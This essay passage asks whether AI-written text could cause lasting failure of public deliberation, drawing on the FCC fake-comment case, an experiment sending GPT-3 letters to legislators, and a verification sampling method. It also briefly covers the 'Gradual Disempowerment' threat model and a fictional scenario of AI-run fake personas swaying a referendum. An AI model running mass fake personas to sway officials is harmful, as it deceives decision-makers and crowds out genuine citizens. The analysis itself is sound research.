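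Even a decade of erosion is catastrophic only if it is irreversible, which is the hardest criterion to establish. Nord and colleagues find that about 70% of the recent episodes in which countries became less democratic have since been reversed, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. Poland, for example, has recovered, and its deliberative score is now 0.85. These are recoveries of political systems, not of online debate, but they are a good reason not to call a low score permanent.

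Suppose a forum's average score for justification is 1.8 when AI writes 10% of the comments and 1.4 when it writes 30%. The forum then bans AI text, and the AI share drops back to 10%. If the average returns to 1.8, the damage was reversible. If it is still 1.4 five years later, the damage has persisted without the extra AI text, perhaps because the careful writers left and did not come back. Nobody can run this test until the AI share falls on some forum, and even then "irreversible" will only mean that the forum has not recovered yet.

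The functional definition comes closest to why people care about deliberation, which is that it helps make decisions legitimate. It also works when AI text scores well on measures of quality. The most sensible definition of catastrophic erosion is therefore a failure of function that does not reverse, with the level of quality and the speed of decline serving as warnings. Public consultations are a good place to test this definition because officials have to read the submissions.

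### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

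The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million fake comments came from a secret campaign by broadband companies, which wanted the repeal. Another 9.3 million fakes supported net neutrality, and one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of those. Together, the fakes make up 17.8 million, or 81%, of the 22 million comments, which leaves about 4.2 million that might be genuine. Some accounts mention only about eight million fakes because they count only the comments in favour of repeal.

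US agencies have to take public comments into account when they write regulations (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). To do that properly, officials needed to know who was commenting, and they did not find out in time. The attorney general's investigators went through tens of thousands of internal emails, along with bank records, invoices and hundreds of millions of data records (Benton Institute, *New York Office of the Attorney General*). They published their findings more than three years after the repeal. To be useful, the functional test therefore has to use the date of the decision as its deadline.

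Officials may still have been able to find usable reasons. An agency doesn't count comments as votes, and a sound argument is still sound under a false name. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner's *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) notes that more than 90% of the fake comments for repeal were not unique, so staff could set the copies aside and read the rest. The consultation, which took place five years before ChatGPT, therefore failed half of the functional test.

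AI could make it fail the other half. Schneier on Security (2021) argues that the fakes came to light because they were crude, and that AI can now produce genuine-seeming comments in huge numbers. If all 22 million comments had been different, reading them at one minute each would have taken one person about 367,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. Investigators could still find invoices if a company had paid for the AI campaign, but not if a student had run it alone.

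Among more recent cases, British officials passed the first half of the test in the vaping consultation because they identified the bots before counting the other responses. The European Commission's tobacco consultation is harder to judge, because even a reliable estimate of the share of responses written by AI would not show how many of the people named on them were real. Other consultations that have received AI-drafted comments are hard to judge for the same reason.

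Officials could settle the question by contacting a random sample of the people named on the comments and asking whether they had sent them. Some real people won't reply, so officials also need to know how often real people do, perhaps from those who spoke in person at a hearing. Then

genuine share = share of the sample who confirm / reply rate among people known to be real.

If 120 of 400 people (30%) confirm and 75% of the hearing's speakers reply, about 40% of the comments are genuine (30% divided by 75%). The sampling error is roughly six points, even for a consultation with 22 million comments. The method fails if fake personas can answer email, so officials would have to contact people by post or check identities.

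### Letters that legislators could not tell apart

Kreps and Kriner tested whether politicians could recognise AI letters. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, on those letters and had it write hundreds more. They then sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 American state legislators, choosing at random who got human letters and who got AI ones. If legislators could spot AI letters, they should have answered fewer of them.

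Reply rates for AI and human letters were statistically indistinguishable on three issues. On the other three, the AI letters got 2% fewer replies on average. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* gives 2% as the gap across all six issues, but the difference is small either way. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that AI letters did better on education. Human letters did better on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

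The experiment is good evidence that AI-written emails got replies, but weaker evidence that nobody noticed them. If half the emails were AI-written and about 15% got a reply, the comparison on each issue has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so a small difference in reply rates could have gone undetected. A reply also doesn't prove that the office was fooled. One office wrote back to "Rebecca", who had called herself a single father, to ask whether that was really her name. That email counts as a response, though whoever wrote it had clearly noticed something. After Kreps and Kriner explained the study, some legislators said they could identify AI emails because they knew how their constituents write. Asking them to sort AI-written emails from human ones would have tested that directly.

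Officials may also stop trusting letters from real people. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) studies what happens when people know that AI might have drafted a message. If a councillor assumes that a chatbot wrote every well-argued letter, she may ignore the parent's letter about the accidents even though the parent wrote every word. Deliberation would then lose part of its function even if no letters were fake. Researchers could test for this by telling a random half of councillors how common AI drafting is and comparing how much weight each half gives to the same letters.

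### Finding the one useful letter

The second half of the functional test is whether officials can find usable reasons. Suppose the council gets 40 letters about the school street, and one writer points out that ambulances use it as a shortcut. The clerk reads all 40 and tells the councillors about the ambulances. A year later a similar proposal draws 4,000 letters, most of them drafted by chatbots, and the clerk has time to read 200. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of seeing a point that appears in only one letter. If it appears in five letters, her chance is still only 23%.

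The average letter in the second pile might get the top DQI code for justification. To detect the failure, researchers would have to list the distinct arguments in letters from people they had verified, then check what share reached the councillors. If that share fell from 90% to 20%, the consultation would have failed. The pass mark is still a matter of judgement, but residents and councillors could discuss whether it is acceptable to miss half of the public's arguments much more easily than whether 1.4 is an acceptable score for justification.

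AI might also prevent this failure. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators use it to sort constituents' concerns, and a clerk with a good sorting tool could find the ambulance letter among 4,000. But summaries by language models tend to underrepresent minority views, and a point that only one person makes is the extreme case of a minority view. The same check would show whether the tool helps.

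### How plausible is a collapse?

Several groups of researchers think a lasting failure is possible, for different reasons. Work by Schroeder and colleagues on AI swarms concerns the first half of the functional test, because a crowd of fake personas hides how many people are speaking. Researchers on epistemic security worry about the second half. In a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that even when good information exists, a society can fail to act in a crisis if its members can't tell which sources to trust.

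*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower route to catastrophic erosion. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they depended on citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies more of what governments need, they have less reason to listen, though no single step looks alarming. Public debate could then score very well on measures of quality but no longer affect decisions. This is an argument about incentives, not an empirical finding. Researchers could test it by tracking how often decisions change after citizens raise a new argument. A steady rate over many years of growing AI use would count against it.

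In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman, who also co-wrote the V-Dem report, imagines a European country in 2029. An AI system drafts a ballot initiative for mass deportations and gathers the signatures, while fake mothers and fake retired soldiers argue for it in thousands of forums. It passes with 58% of the vote, and every formal step works as designed. The story shows how a measure based mainly on institutions could miss a functional failure. The real events Altman cites are weaker support because they include the 2016 Brexit vote and Chile's 2022 constitutional plebiscite, both held before ChatGPT's release.

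On the other side, Kotran once warned that deepfakes could cause "a cascade of crises" but is now more hopeful, partly because Harvard's Ash Center knew of no standout case in the 2026 midterms by late October. The lack of such a case is evidence against a sudden collapse, since the tools were cheap and campaigns had every reason to use them. But it is weak evidence about slow erosion, because it concerns deepfakes and voters' beliefs, not whether people answered each other or whether officials could find their arguments. It also doesn't cover the last days of the campaign.

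Even Kreps and Kriner, who call the threat to democracy "immediate and severe", accept that political persuasion is difficult and that misinformation will not necessarily change minds. They also note that opinion polls were still mostly safe from AI-generated content in 2023, which gives officials another way to learn what the public wants. A poll is only a partial substitute, because the council could learn from it how many residents oppose the closure but not that ambulances use the street.

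So far, there is evidence that particular consultations have failed, at least one of them without modern AI. The evidence does not show that AI has caused a national collapse in public deliberation, and it is too early to know whether any damage will last.

### No measurable limit in the EU's code of practice

Regulators have not set a threshold either. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four named risks, including "harmful manipulation" of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, they must define their own measurable tiers, based mainly on what their models can do, and say which tiers they consider acceptable.

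The code lets companies set their own thresholds. It sets no maximum for the AI share of a consultation and no minimum for any measure of debate quality. A company could define a tier by how far its model shifts opinions in an experiment like the one in Hackenburg et al. That would limit each model's persuasive power, but several models below the limit could still flood the same consultation.
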